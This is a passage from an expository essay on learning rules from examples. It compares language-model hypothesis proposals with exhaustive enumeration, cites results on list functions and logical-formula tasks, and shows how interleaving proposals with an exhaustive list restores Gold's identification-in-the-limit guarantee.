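So 1/p understates how much computation the search takes, because it includes only the number of proposals and not the computation that goes into each one. Singhal and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes per call. On average, learning took 2.1 seconds per example, or about seven minutes for 200 examples. The finished program then labelled an input in 0.2 seconds, while GPT-5-Thinking took 54 seconds to label one directly.

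### Familiar and unfamiliar rules

Primes, palindromes and balanced brackets are textbook exercises, so a language model's training data surely contain many programs for them. These tasks favour the language model, and its p could be far lower for an equally short rule that nobody has written about.

Shifted primality is a useful test of this, because its program adds only "+ 47" to the program for primes. Accuracy fell from 100 to 80.6 percent, and five rewordings of the request gave between 78 and 87 percent. Singhal and colleagues take the score as a sign that the method often finds real structure and doesn't just memorise primality patterns, but the drop seems more informative. A simple program that tried every offset from 0 to 100 would find the rule, so the errors came from the proposals and not from a lack of data.

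The SHA-256 rule is also short, because Python has a built-in function that computes SHA-256. If somebody proposed the rule, a hundred examples would quickly confirm it. But its labels look random, so they give no hint that SHA-256 produced them.

Other work suggests that familiarity matters. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested whether language models could construct finite automata for regular languages. The models succeeded on 84 to 90 percent of familiar problems, but on only 21 to 59 percent of newly generated ones when asked directly. The new problems were also structurally complex, so novelty may not explain the whole difference. The task also required translating a description rather than learning from examples.

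The model does not always need to recognise the data, though. Singhal and colleagues also disguised five real data sets, including one on income, by rescaling and shifting the numbers. Their method did about as well on these as standard statistical learners.

### List functions and human learners

People also learn rules from a few examples without going through every possibility. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues tested 389 people on 100 *list functions*, rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats each number, so that 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. Nearly everybody learned it within three examples. A harder rule outputs the list's third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then its fifth and seventh. About half of the participants never found it, even with up to eleven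 examples.

In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 tasks to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each set of examples, the model wrote 64 descriptions of possible rules in English and condensed them into eight. It then wrote up to eight programs for each description and revised the programs that failed. This took up to 257 calls to the model.

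| Learner | Average accuracy on the next example |
|---|---|
| People | 52.1 percent |
| GPT-4o with proposals and checking | 48.7 percent |
| GPT-4o writing one program directly | 35.9 percent |

Most of the failures began with the proposals. Checking can only select from the hypotheses the model proposes, and at least one of the 64 descriptions matched the true rule in only 46.4 percent of trials. When a correct description remained after the condensing step, the final program passed the test 95.9 percent of the time. Revision mostly fixed coding errors and rarely corrected a wrong hypothesis.

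The checking was weak too, because each trial tested the program on only one new list. Another language model compared the successful programs with the true rules and classified 45.4 percent of the programs as not matching. Some of its classifications could be wrong, but one example is too little to confirm a rule.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of task with 250 functions. Five proposals from GPT-4 predicted which rules people find easy or hard much better than a symbolic search through up to 500,000 programs. This comparison measures resemblance to people, not success at learning. The method also reproduces a human weakness, which is sensitivity to the order of examples. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", even if 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes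 near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. A learner in Gold's sense must reach the right answer in either order. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn what the pretrained model doesn't already understand.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's proposals with exhaustive search for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to coloured-grid puzzles. Both methods started from a correct program for each puzzle. The exhaustive search tried every change to a single line, about 40,000 changes per puzzle over 400 puzzles. With 15 proposals for each wrong answer, the language model found 89 percent of the matching programs that this search had found. It could also change several lines together, and it explained about twice as many wrong answers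 as the exhaustive search did. The aim was to reproduce errors, not to learn the correct rule, but the reduction in search is the same kind that p measures.

### Newer models and harder rules

Results from 2026 show that fitting the examples has become much easier than finding the rule. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) introduced tasks in which the learner sees several small worlds of objects with properties and relations. Some objects are labeled, and the learner must write one logical formula that is true of exactly the labeled objects in every world.

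*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) describes a method that gives the language model feedback. In each of up to six rounds, a program tests each formula on every object, tries small repairs, and shows the model the best formula so far with its remaining errors. The table gives results for 64 deliberately difficult tasks, with models that were recent in August 2026.

| Model | Fits all the examples | Also correct on all new worlds |
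|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 percent | 32.8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.2 percent | 32.8 percent |
| Fable 5 | 75.0 percent | 26.6 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 48.4 percent | 23.4 percent |

Without feedback or repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol fitted the examples in 78.1 percent of tasks, and in 29.7 percent of tasks its formula was also correct on new worlds. The feedback therefore helped more with fitting than with finding the rule. Many of the formulas were long lists of special cases. Every formula no larger than the one that generated the labels was correct on the new worlds, but at most 1.7 percent of those more than 25 components larger were. If it can finish the search, an enumeration learner that tries short hypotheses first has an advantage here.

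People still did better than models in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games in which the player must work out a hidden rule and act on it. On average, they outperformed the strongest model by 13 percent on efficient success, which excludes wins by brute force, and by 30 percent on stating the rule.

There is little reason to rely on a model's proposals where a fast exact algorithm exists. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on simple rules for rewriting strings, such as changing *b* to *a* whenever it follows *ba*. These rules have characteristic samples of polynomial size, from which a known algorithm always recovers the rule in polynomial time. Models up to OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, struggled even when given sufficient data. Newer models may do better, but they could at most match the algorithm's guarantee.

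### Recovering Gold's guarantee

Proposals and checking alone do not identify a class in the limit, because the language model may never propose the target. The learner can restore the guarantee for labelled examples by alternating the proposals with an exhaustive list. It needs the same kind of list as plain enumeration, from which it builds a merged list:

1. Reserve the odd positions for the language model's proposals, and put the entries of the exhaustive list in the even positions, in order.
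2. On first reaching an odd position, show the model all the data so far and write its proposal there permanently.
3. Always guess the first hypothesis on the merged list that fits every example so far.

If the target is at position i on the exhaustive list, it is at position 2i on the merged list. The proof for plain enumeration then applies, however bad the proposals are. The learner settles on a correct hypothesis at position 2i or earlier, after at most 2i − 1 mind changes.

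Suppose the target is the multiples of 78, and the first example is 8,580, marked "in". The model proposes the multiples of 8,580. The next example, 3,822, is also marked "in", which refutes that hypothesis. The learner moves to position 2, the multiples of 1, which is refuted when 5 is marked "out". At position 3 the model is given all three examples, computes the greatest common divisor of the first two and proposes the multiples of 78, so the learner is right after two mind changes. Plain enumeration would instead move on to the multiples of 2, and might still have to reject those of 3, 6, 13, 26 and 39.

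The proposals must keep their places in the list. If the learner instead requested a new proposal after every refutation and always chose it over the hypotheses in the list, it could fail in the same way Levin's search can, by adopting one program after another that only memorises the strings marked "in" so far.

Every proposed program must also give an answer on every input. The learner can ensure this by giving each program a time limit and counting an unfinished run as "out". Too short a limit may make a correct program give wrong answers, but the target is still on the exhaustive list.

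With positive examples only, the argument fails, because a single proposal that is too large can keep the learner from ever reaching the target.

The proposals may all be wrong, in which case the learner is no faster than before. Strictly alternating between proposals and listed candidates can make it far slower, since a call to a language model may take minutes while a computer can test a billion listed candidates in a second. It is better to divide the running time equally between the model and the exhaustive search, much as Levin's search divides its time among programs, and to add each proposal to the merged list when it is ready. The exhaustive search then takes about twice as long, or 6,400 years instead of 3,200 for programs of 20 symbols, but the learner doesn't have to search that far if the model finds the target early.

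Practical systems already combine the two kinds of search. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance*, note that a language model may never output a solution even if one exists, whereas symbolic search can guarantee finding it. They use the model's next-symbol probabilities to guide a symbolic search, which abandons a partial program as soon as no completion can be correct. For example, a function that should insert a number into a list can't return an empty list. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method solved 30 of 32 problems, while the model alone solved none and the best search without a model solved 22. The problems were given as logical specifications instead of examples, so the system could look for a proof that a program was correct, which a learner in Gold's model can't do.

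Batzoglou tried a simpler combination that runs a symbolic solver for up to 30 minutes and calls the language model only if the solver fails. Compared with using the model on every task, this raised the share of tasks with a fitting formula by 2 to 12 percentage points and cut model calls by 8 to 47 percent. But with GPT-5.6 Sol and the more general of two solvers, the share of tasks with a formula that was also correct on new worlds fell from 32.8 to 29.7 percent. The system stops at the solver's first fitting formula, while a learner in Gold's model would keep testing it against new examples.
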